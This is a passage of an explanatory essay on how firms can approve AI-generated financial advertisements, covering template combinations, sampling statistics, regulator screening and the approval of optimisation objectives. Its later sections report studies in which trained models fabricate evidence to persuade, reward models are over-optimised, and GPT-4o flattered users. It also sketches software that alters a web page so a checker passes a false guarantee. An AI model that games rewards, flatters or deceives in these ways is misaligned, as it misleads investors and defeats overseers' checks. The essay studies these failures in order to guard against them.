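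The certificate therefore covers the individual parts, while the company remains responsible for how they are combined. A company could breach the code with a misleading page even if every part of that page had a valid certificate. This compromise is reasonable because no doctor could certify 32,760 combinations, but the code does not specify how thoroughly a signatory must consider context. The PMCPA's *Guidance about certification* (2016), now archived, told companies to ensure that dynamic content met the code both on its own and in context. The current wording seems less strict, although companies have little reason to check less because they are responsible for every viewing scenario.

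The PMCPA also allows closed slots. A company can add a name or date to a promotional invitation after certification, according to *Do companies need to certify the final form of all invitations*. The PMCPA is more cautious than FINRA about layout. *Does material have to be certified for each platform it appears on* requires a separate certificate for each version of an advertisement if the text, artwork or overall impression differs substantively between a computer and a phone. Even when the content is the same, the signatory should look at it on each commonly used device. The PMCPA's approach seems better suited to automated advertising, because cropping can hide a warning even when the text is unchanged.

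Financial promotions in Britain come under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. With some exemptions, a business that the financial regulators have not authorised may invite people to invest only if an authorised firm has approved "the content of the communication". The approving firm must first confirm that the promotion complies with the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and must withdraw its approval if it learns that the promotion no longer complies. Since February 2024, most firms have also needed the FCA's specific permission to approve promotions for outsiders. An authorised brokerage can issue its own advertisements without section 21 approval, but they must still follow the FCA's rules on content.

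Section 21 is about the content of a communication and has no provision for approving parts of one. An authorised firm might approve a closed template and argue that it knew the content of every variant. That would be much harder to argue about sentences a language model had yet to write. The FCA's rules already contain a similar limit. A firm may not approve a promotion to be made during a visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue", where nobody can know the content beforehand. The FCA wrote that rule with salespeople in mind, but an investment chatbot presents the same difficulty.

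### Two acceptable lines, one false promise

Suppose the brokerage's approved headlines include "Returns of 8% last year" and "Your savings are protected". The fund did return 8%, and the description below the headline gives the performance figures that the rules require. The second headline refers to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing cash and securities if a US brokerage fails, but does not cover investment losses. A strict principal might object to "protected" even if that headline appeared without the other, but it is defensible in an advertisement about the safety of the firm.

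When the software puts the two together, the advertisement reads:

"Returns of 8% last year. Your savings are protected."

A reader will probably conclude that the 8% is safe, or at least that the fund cannot lose money, though neither headline states this. Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains how such meanings arise. People assume that whatever a speaker says is relevant, and they fill in the connection themselves. When "protected" comes after "8%", the obvious connection is that the protection applies to the return.

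Each part is acceptable here but the combination is not, and Rule 2210 applies to the whole. Statements must be clear and not misleading "within the context in which they are made", and a firm may not imply that past performance will recur. The newly approved change on projected returns would not make this pair acceptable, because a projection is not a guarantee.

The same problem arises in emails with attachments. In *Email Attachments*, a thread on PAAB's help forum, PAAB staff describe an email in which one document's title names an area of medicine and another's names a brand. Together, the titles link the drug to a use, so the email needs balancing information that neither title would need alone.

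### Finding and blocking the bad pairs

A manager who has read every line still has to think about which lines may meet. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the work:

| Parts | Pairs | Sets of three | Time to read all the pairs at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 | 53 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 41 hours |
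| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about two working years |

A manager can easily check every pair among 15 headlines by reading finished advertisements chosen so that every pair appears. Each full-size search advertisement shows three headlines and so contains three pairs, so covering all 105 pairs takes at least 35 advertisements. The solution to an equivalent puzzle shows that 35 are enough. In 1850 the mathematician Thomas Kirkman posed the problem of arranging fifteen schoolgirls to walk three abreast every day for a week so that no two walk together twice. If the manager also uses a different pair of descriptions for each "day" of five advertisements, the same 35 advertisements show every headline with every description, and every description with every other.

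At two minutes each, reading them takes 70 minutes. Choosing 35 advertisements at random would be much less reliable. Any given pair of headlines appears in one full-size advertisement in 35, so a random selection would miss it with probability

(34/35)^35 ≈ 0.36

The designed set can still miss misleading combinations. The order of headlines can matter, as it did with "Aims for 6% a Year" and "Guaranteed: No Entry Fee", and showing every headline directly after every other one takes more advertisements (140 are enough). The set could also miss a false impression that takes three headlines to create. The manager also has to recognise the problem when it appears.

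Once the manager has found a bad pair, the firm can forbid it. A rule that keeps the 8% headline and the protection headline apart removes 936 of the 32,760 full-size advertisements, or one in 35. In a responsive search ad, the advertiser can get the same effect by pinning both headlines to the first position, which only one headline can fill. This method is blunter because one of the two must then appear in every advertisement, which leaves only 3,744 combinations. The firm would also have to switch off any feature that can override pins.

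For a large library of parts, it is more practical to forbid pairs of categories than pairs of lines. If the brokerage labels 100 lines as being about performance, protection, fees, risk, service or the company's history, it has 15 pairs of categories to consider instead of thousands of pairs of lines. It could then forbid any performance line from appearing with any protection line. PAAB accepts this approach for emails. A company need not submit every combination once PAAB has approved the email template and the way the attachments will be named, and the company has confirmed that it will attach only approved items and keep branded and unbranded ones apart. The method relies on correct labels, but a line such as "Steady through every storm" is arguably about both performance and protection.

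Pinning "Protection does not cover investment losses" in the first description is a weaker remedy. It would correct much of the false impression, but only for people who read that far. FINRA allows information in a footnote only if this does not hinder an investor's understanding, and a firm may not use a linked explanation to fix an advertisement that is misleading on its face. A disclosure works best when the headlines are true but incomplete. If the headlines together imply a false promise, the firm should keep them from appearing together.

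### What a closed template gives up

One objection is that a closed template gives up the main benefit of generative AI. If a person must know every value beforehand, the firm could use mail-merge software instead. Microsoft's *Building AI-ready creative*, written for advertisers, recommends supplying content in pieces so that AI can "pull, recombine, and adapt" messages for each customer.

Pulling and recombining are both possible with a closed template, and only adapting the wording opens it. A firm can also use the model before the template closes. Suppose the brokerage asks a language model for 200 lines. The manager reads them in 100 minutes and keeps 20 openings, 20 reasons to invest and 10 closing lines. Together they make

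20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000

advertisements. A set of 400 can show every pair of lines from different slots, and reading those at 30 seconds each takes another three hours and 20 minutes. In five hours, the manager has read every line and seen every pair, whereas reading all 4,000 advertisements would take 33 hours. The model has still supplied wording that nobody at the firm would have thought of, and the platform can still test which versions work.

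The firm loses some flexibility, because the software cannot respond to this morning's news or write to one customer's circumstances in new words, and it cannot try a 51st line until somebody has read it. How much this costs in sales will vary from firm to firm. For an investment fund the loss is probably worth accepting, because an unexpected phrase can break a rule. The loss is smaller for routine messages such as balance summaries, price alerts and order confirmations, where customers want the right number rather than original wording. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, FINRA asks firms what trouble they have supervising factual messages that a system generates without anyone writing the content. Many of these messages are already closed templates.

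The objection is strongest for conversation. A customer may ask whether the fund could lose half its value before they retire in March, and a slogan from an approved list would be a poor answer. The brokerage could approve answers to the 200 most common questions, with slots for dates and figures, and have the software choose among them. For any other question, it would need to let the software write free text or have a person answer.

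## Approving a sample

Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might produce when it writes freely, but a manager can read some of the results and judge the rest from those. Suppose the brokerage's manager picks 300 of the 10,000 advertisements at random, reads them in two and a half hours and finds nothing wrong. That supports a much weaker conclusion than that the whole batch is clean, though the manager may feel that it is.

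### How many faults a clean sample can hide

Let p be the share of the batch that is bad. Each random draw has a probability of 1 − p of being good, so the probability that all n draws are good is about (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

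p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). With 300 clean advertisements, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 could still be bad. The 95% confidence means that if more than 100 were bad, fewer than 1 in 20 random samples of 300 would come out clean.

If only ten are bad, the manager will probably see none of them. Each of the ten has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that at least one gets in is

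1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

or 26%. Larger samples do better, but slowly. The rule of three slightly overstates the bound when the sample is a large part of the batch, and this table corrects for that:

| Advertisements read | Time at 30 seconds each | Bad advertisements there could still be if all are clean | Chance of including at least one of ten bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | about 300 | 10% |
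| 300 | 2.5 hours | about 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | about 28 | 65% |
| 2,600 | 22 hours | about 10 | 95% |

If only one advertisement were bad, the manager would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Removing only the bad advertisements found in a sample also leaves most of them in the batch. A sample of 2,600 contains 2.6 of the ten bad advertisements on average, and the other seven or so would still go out unless the manager followed up.

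These figures assume that the manager notices every fault in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same point about drug trials: before taking comfort from a trial with no recorded side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the manager notices a fault with probability s, each draw reveals one with probability ps, and the bound becomes

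p ≈ 3/(ns)

A manager who misses 30% of bad advertisements, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, has an s of 0.7. A clean sample of 300 is then consistent with up to about 143 bad advertisements, compared with 100 if the manager misses none. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit is about 735.

### Batches that a buyer can refuse

Manufacturers have used samples to accept or reject whole batches for about a century. The method, called acceptance sampling, owes much to Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, explains why the American military used it for bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroyed it, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested might have sent faulty ones into battle.

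The buyer and seller first agree on a tolerable fault rate. An inspector then draws a random sample from each lot (the batch on offer) and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. Suppose a buyer decides that 100 defective bolts in a lot of 10,000 are acceptable. The buyer inspects 200 bolts and accepts the lot if no more than five are defective. A lot with 1% defective bolts passes about 98% of the time, one with 3% passes 44% of the time, and one with 5% passes 6% of the time.

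The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced a 1999 edition in January. Its plans depend on an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items that the parties will tolerate. If quality falls, inspectors switch to a stricter plan or stop accepting lots based on samples. If quality stays high, they can take smaller samples or skip some lots. ISO says the standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so it could reasonably be used for advertisements.

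Acceptance sampling is partly meant to influence the seller, through what ISO calls the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". A manager who rejects a language model's work puts no such pressure on the model. The company that sells the tool might feel it, but only if its contract lets the brokerage refuse to pay for a bad batch.

The brokerage must also be willing to reject the batch. If nobody would delay tomorrow's launch over a failed sample, reading the sample makes no difference. Drawing new samples until one is clean also defeats the method, though less obviously. With 100 bad advertisements in the batch, one sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, but ten such samples have nearly a 40% chance of including a clean one. After a failure, the firm should read the rest of the batch or find the cause and make a new batch.

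After finding no false claims in a sample, a manager could honestly sign this statement: "I read 300 advertisements chosen at random from these 10,000 and found no false claims. I authorise the batch, knowing that about 1% could be faulty." Nobody has examined the other 9,700 advertisements, and the sample supports only an estimate of how many are faulty. The statement is true, unlike Jeffrey Stephan's affidavits, but it would not satisfy FINRA's present rule.

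### When a known error rate is enough

Approving a sample may be enough when faults cost the firm little. If the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, reading all 10,000 advertisements costs $5,000 and reading 300 costs $150. Suppose the worst likely fault is a badly cropped logo that costs the firm $10 in lost business. Even 100 of these faults would cost only $1,000, so it would not be worth spending $5,000 to look for them.

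However, an error rate gives every fault the same weight. A customer who invests $50,000 because of a false guarantee could cost the firm far more than reading the whole batch would have. A manager may accept 100 badly cropped images but not one false guarantee, so a single rate for "faulty advertisements" is of little use. The ISO standard sorts faults into classes and has special provisions for critical ones.

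Every approval accepts some risk, and sampling has the advantage of letting the manager estimate it, but sampling leaves many more faults behind than a full review. A manager who reads all 10,000 advertisements and misses 30% of the bad ones will let three of the ten through. If the same manager reads 300 at random and removes only the faults found there, an average of 9.8 of the ten bad advertisements remain.

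The brokerage could therefore use a random sample to check crops, spelling and tone. For false guarantees, it could instead have someone read every advertisement that mentions returns, or use closed templates in which such guarantees cannot appear.

### Drawing a fair sample

The rule of three holds only if every advertisement has the same chance of selection. The manager could number them from 1 to 10,000 and use a random number generator to choose 300. Reading the first 300 in the file is a poor substitute, because the file may be sorted by fund or template. Sample lines chosen by the tool, such as those in Google's AI Brief, are even weaker evidence about the batch. Nobody outside Google knows how well they represent the advertisements that will run.

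The sample must also come from the process that the manager wants to judge. ISO's sampling plans are meant for goods that one producer makes by one process, and are applied separately to each process if there are several. An AI tool may soon change. Google can refresh its generated lines within 48 hours, so a sample drawn on Monday may be a poor guide to Thursday's advertisements.

If the manager draws single advertisements at random from a finished batch, the bound for that batch is valid even if the faults are clustered. It may be more convenient to pick 30 templates at random and read ten advertisements from each. But if a faulty template spoils every advertisement made from it, reading ten gives no more information than reading one, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 3/300, or 1%.

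Errors often cluster. When the ASA studied environmental claims by travel agents, it judged 213 advertisements likely to break the rules, and they came from 23 advertisers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A manager who finds one false guarantee can use this clustering to find others, by checking variants made from the same template or the same rows of data.

A fair sample of the advertisements may not represent what people see, because the platform's software decides after the review how often to show each one. In the earlier example, it gave the ten bad advertisements 20% of all viewings. A sample of advertisements taken before launch can't reveal this, so the firm would need to sample viewings. If 20% of viewings are bad, 14 drawn at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The firm could show the campaign to a small audience and check a sample of those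 viewings before paying for the rest, although a few people would already have seen the false promise.

### Reading more where the risk is

A manager who knows where faults are likely can catch more of them with stratified sampling than by drawing evenly from the whole batch. Stratified sampling means dividing the batch into groups (strata) and deciding how many items to read from each. The ASA's *environmental claims in travel agent ads* covers 362,000 advertisements from between August 2024 and June 2025, of which only 319 made an environmental claim. Of those, 213 (67%) were likely to break the rules. A random sample of 300 from the full set would have had about a 16% chance of including any of the 213. Reading the 319 ads with claims takes about the same effort and covers all 213, provided the software found every claim.

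The brokerage could read all 200 advertisements flagged by the earlier word search, and 300 chosen at random from the remaining 9,800. If those 300 were clean, up to about 98 of the 9,800 could still be bad. The low-risk group is worth sampling because people's guesses about risk can be wrong. An ASA trial found that about 2% of alcohol advertisements very likely broke the rules, while 48% of those for alcohol-free drinks had potential problems. Most of the alcohol-free advertisements with potential problems failed to state clearly how much alcohol the drink contained, which someone looking for irresponsible drinking could easily overlook.

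A small group of advertisements can contain many bad ones even when the overall bound is low. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on the monitoring of medicines, notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups, such as patients of one age. Suppose 1,000 of the campaign's 10,000 advertisements are in Spanish. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. If all 30 are clean, the bound for Spanish advertisements is 10%, so up to 100 of the 1,000 could be bad. To get the bound down to 1%, someone would have to read 300 in Spanish.

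A firm can combine samples over time if the generator doesn't change. Ten clean weekly samples of 300 make 3,000 clean advertisements, which lowers the bound on the tool's error rate to 0.1%. If the vendor then updates the model, the count starts again, and the next clean sample supports a bound of only 1%. The same applies to a new prompt, data file or template, though the firm only needs to resample the advertisements that the change could affect. A firm therefore has reason to ask its vendor for notice of updates, since it can't restart the count for a change it doesn't know about.

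### How the British regulator screens 60 million advertisements

Software can also check every item and pass the suspicious ones to people. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes one such system, which collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites. AI models pick out those on a given topic and flag possible breaches. Experts then review the flagged advertisements and decide whether to act. The results are also used to improve the system, according to the *Annual Report 2025* that the ASA published with CAP, the committees that write the advertising codes.

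The system processed 59.6 million advertisements in 2025, up from 28 million the year before. One person reading each for 30 seconds would need about 240 working years. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports that 68 of 298 formal rulings began with its data science work. The regulator had 22,383 advertisements amended or removed, 34% fewer than in 2024, so scanning more advertisements does not necessarily lead to more corrections.

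The alcohol trial shows most clearly how well the screening works. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), the ASA gave a language model the alcohol rules, examples of past rulings and some principles its experts use. The model assessed nearly 6,000 advertisements from one month. Experts reviewed every advertisement it flagged and found possible problems in about 40% of them. They also checked a sample of the advertisements the model had passed. From this, the ASA estimated that the model had caught about 65% of the problem cases.

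Without that check on unflagged advertisements, the ASA would have known how often the model raised false alarms but not how much it missed. In a 2025 article, Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, said that monitoring of about 140,000 airline advertisements had found five that were clearly non-compliant. The experts see what the software flags, so the true number may be higher.

These rates would not be good enough for the brokerage. If the same model screened its 10,000 advertisements and had a 65% chance of catching each of the ten bad ones, the chance of catching all ten would be about 1%. There would also be far more false alarms for each real fault than in the alcohol trial. If about 4% of the advertisements in that trial had problems, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. At that rate, the brokerage's manager would receive about 400 false alarms along with six or seven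 bad advertisements. Reading them would take three and a half hours instead of 83, but three or four false promises would go unread.

A firm can reduce the number of cases a screen misses by having it flag more of them. In *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the ASA was looking for people who seemed to be under 25, but had its software flag anyone who might be under 30. The five-year margin allowed for errors by the software, but also gave the experts more faces to check.

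Unlike the brokerage's manager, the ASA looks for breaches among advertisements that are already running. Its silence about an advertisement does not mean that anyone there has approved it.

### Combining human and machine labels

When software labels every item and people label some, the human labels can correct the software's totals. For its *Pulse Report* (2026), the ASA searched 7.7 million advertisements for environmental claims, without judging whether they broke any rules. The software flagged 61,000. Tests against advertisements that people had labelled suggested that 87% of its flags were right and that it found 63% of all such claims. The true number was therefore probably nearer to

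61,000 × 0.87 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 84,000

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for such corrections in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). People label a random sample that the software has also labelled, and the average difference between the two adjusts the software's figure for the whole batch:

estimate = software's rate for the batch + (human rate − software's rate) in the sample

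Suppose the fault is more common, such as leaving out a fee. Software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 advertisements as faulty, or 10%. The manager reads 500 at random and marks 50 as faulty, also 10%, but the software marked only 46 of those 500, or 9.2%. Adding the difference of 0.8 percentage points to the software's overall rate gives an estimate of 10.8%, or 1,080 faulty advertisements. If the manager and the software disagreed about only eight of the 500, the 95% interval runs from about 9.5% to 12.1%. With the manager's labels alone, it would run from 7.4% to 12.6%, and the manager would have to read about 2,200 advertisements to make it as narrow.

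The correction works even if the software is poor, although the interval is then wider. It helps much less when faults are very rare. With ten bad advertisements in 10,000, a random sample of 500 contains none of them 60% of the time, so the people labelling it would often find nothing that the software had missed. The method estimates how many advertisements are faulty but does not identify the ones the software missed.

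Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and other colleagues described in 2022, helps with deciding which items a person should read. Suppose the software gives each advertisement a risk score, and the manager reads those above some threshold. The firm wants the software to send the manager at least 90% of bad advertisements on average. It collects n known bad examples and chooses a threshold at which the software misses few enough of them that

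(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10

With 99 examples, the threshold may miss up to nine. The extra 1 allows for the next bad advertisement. It also means that a firm cannot promise a low miss rate from only a handful of examples. To keep the average miss rate to 5%, it needs at least 19 bad examples, even if the software catches every one.

The guarantee holds only if future bad advertisements resemble the examples. At its present error rate, the brokerage would have to read about 99,000 advertisements to find 99 bad ones. It could write the examples itself, but then the guarantee would cover only the kinds of false promise its staff had thought of. Even with good examples and a 10% miss rate, on average one of the ten bad advertisements would score below the threshold and go out unread. A manager who overlooks 30% of the other nine would let nearly three more through.

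## Approving an objective

Reviewers use sampling and screening to find bad advertisements in a batch that already exists. A manager who approves an objective accepts advertisements that nobody has written yet, based on what the software will try to achieve. Suppose the objective reads "Maximise clicks. Stay truthful." After a week of trying different wordings, the software settles on one that promises a guaranteed return. The manager never asked for a false promise, but approved the goal of maximising clicks that led to it.

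The platform records every click, so the software can rank any two advertisements by click rate, but nobody records how truthful an advertisement is. Unless the firm adds a check, the instruction to "stay truthful" in the prompt may influence what a language model writes, but it does not affect which version the platform then selects.

### How a search for clicks finds the false promise

Clicks are a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for something harder to measure. What the brokerage really wants is customers who understand the fund and keep their money in it. Suppose it could work out what each click is eventually worth, after refunds, complaints and fines:

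| Advertisement | Clicks per 1,000 viewings | Worth of each click | Worth per 1,000 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A low-cost fund for patient savers" | 20 | $2 | $40 |
| "Our fund returned 8% last year" | 25 | $2 | $50 |
| "A guaranteed 8% a year" | 40 | −$5 | −$200 |

Ranking by clicks puts the first two advertisements in the right order, so a manager who tested the objective on only those two would find nothing wrong with it. The third gets the most clicks and is the only one that loses money. It wins because it falsely offers a guaranteed 8%, which no honest advertisement for this fund can do.

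The harder the software searches, the more likely it is to find an advertisement like the third. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a false guarantee, and that these drafts always draw more clicks than honest ones. If the software tries n drafts and runs the winner, the chance that the winner is false is

1 − 0.999^n

| Drafts tried | Chance that the winner is false |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
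| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The tool has the same error rate in every row, so that rate is a poor guide to the chance that the advertisement chosen to run makes a false promise. In practice that chance would rise more slowly, because false promises don't always win and click counts are noisy. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, a general problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

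### Meta's model trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write advertisements that win clicks. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several texts, all written by people, with the same picture and audience. From these tests Meta collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text, and noted which in each pair had the higher click rate. It used the pairs to train a reward model that scores any text. A language model called AdLlama then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained AdLlama further to make it more likely to write high-scoring text.

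Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 variations. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an older model that imitated chosen examples. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations.

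The study reports clicks, viewings and the number of advertisements, but not whether the text was true, so it can't show whether the extra clicks came from clearer writing or bigger promises. Clicks were also a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on.

Meta chose AdLlama's objective, but advertisers could read the suggestions before accepting them and had to select each variation, up to five. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could also account for how likely advertisers are to select a text. That might make the suggestions more useful, but it would also reward mistakes that advertisers tend to overlook.

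### Winning simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured deception as well as success, though mostly with simulated audiences. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronic products, a model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Another language model played the customers, with a different character description for each. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the pitches on the winning ones. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

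They ran the same experiment with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. Every prompt told the model to stay faithful to its source. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles:

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
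| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speech contains figures not in the source | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Post contains figures not in the source | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

One product was a sports watch case. Before training, the pitch did not mention the case's material. After training on winners, it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training on both winners and comments, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone". The product description did not mention silicone.

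The training made the pitches more persuasive. Llama's trained pitches beat its untrained ones in about 56% of simulated comparisons, and real people also preferred them in 56% of choices (520 of 925). But only 38 people made those choices, and the significance test treated each choice as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The paper's headline figures overstate its findings. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from training on winning pitches alone, while the rise came from training that also used comments. The election figures likewise pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. In three runs of the check before training, the count ranged from 18 to 26, so chance could explain much of the difference.

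Some results don't fit the idea of a bargain. After training, Qwen's pitches misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of character, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but unsupported figures in speeches did not rise on average. Every prompt asked for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much that instruction helped. But the instruction was not enough to prevent false claims, and training for success can make them more common.

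### When the reward conflicts with the instruction

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a related experiment. Small language models acted as prosecutors in 1,221 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could identify invented evidence more reliably than in an ordinary argument.

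When a juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not distinguish them from fabrication, so training could reinforce whichever shifted belief.

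Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Written guidance on which methods were acceptable reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6% and 14% in the two models before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. The models sometimes correctly identified the forbidden methods in their written reasoning and used them anyway. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at recognising it but left their use of forbidden methods almost unchanged.

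Subtracting points for each forbidden method worked better. It cut the use of these methods by more than half, but the models gained much less persuasive power. Distortions of the facts were harder to remove than pressure on the juror. The same AI judge imposed the penalties and counted the offences, so some of the improvement may have come from the models learning what that judge missed. For the brokerage, this suggests that "stay truthful" should affect the score as well as appear in the prompt.

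*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from real people. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Where extra training and prompting made the models more persuasive, the models also became less accurate. The conversations were about politics, so the size of the effect may differ for investment advertising.

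Exaggeration may matter most when the products are alike. In the simulated markets of *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), platforms sometimes recommended the same item, and the one that exaggerated won 79.7% of those contests. Many investment funds track the same index and hold nearly the same shares, so much of an investor's choice between them depends on the wording of their advertisements.

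### Honest advertisements, skewed audiences

An objective can also produce a bad result even when every advertisement is true. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job and housing advertisements on Facebook and chose the same broad audience for each. Facebook's software decided who in that audience saw them. The people who saw the job advertisements were about 90% male for lumber industry jobs, about 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and about 75% Black for taxi jobs.

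The advertisers had not chosen this skew. Part of it came from the software's predictions about who would find an advertisement relevant, and part from market effects, since some groups cost more to reach and the budget affected who saw the advertisement. A manager who read every advertisement would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the pattern of who saw them.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertising, and the two sides announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. For housing advertisements, it agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce skewed delivery. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to narrow the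 gap.

Targets agreed in January 2023 required Meta, by the end of that year, to keep the gap for sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and the gap for estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less in 81.0% of them. Meta said it would extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, and the settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026. The system corrects delivery only because Meta now measures who sees the advertisements, which was not part of the original objective.

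### Teaching a model what people approve

Could the brokerage replace clicks with something closer to its manager's own judgement? Reward models are usually trained for this purpose. People judge a sample of outputs, often by choosing the better of two, and the model learns to predict their choices. It can then score millions of outputs that nobody has read. In the standard method, which Meta also used, the predicted probability that people prefer text A to text B depends on the difference between their scores:

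P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The manager could compare 2,000 pairs of advertisements, always preferring the accurate one, and let the model apply those preferences to the rest. The manager would still be approving only a sample. How well this works depends on how closely the model's predictions match the manager's choices. Meta's reward model picked the text with more clicks in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, though this was enough to improve the click rate.

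A reward model can be right on average and still be a poor target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, measured what happens when training optimises too heavily against one. Asking people to judge every output would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first. As training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold-standard score levelled off and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

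For the kind of training that Meta used, the gold-standard score roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. Beyond that point, the outputs are worse than if nobody had optimised them.

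Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve when researchers trained language models directly on people's preferences. It is also still unclear how many human judgements would be enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's group varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. A firm therefore can't use these results to calculate how many pairs its manager should compare.

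Over-optimisation has also appeared in commercial products. While training AdLlama, Meta found that the reward model's score kept rising after the text had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the model.

OpenAI noticed a similar problem only after release. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had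 noticed something before the launch that users' ratings did not capture. They felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because it had done well in trials with users, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Some faults develop over several steps that each look harmless. Suppose the brokerage's software writes both the fund's web page and its advertisements, and a checker compares the advertisements with the page. If the software first adds "guaranteed" to the page, an advertisement that promises a guaranteed return will pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding results, so clicks on the advertisement would also reinforce the earlier change to the page.

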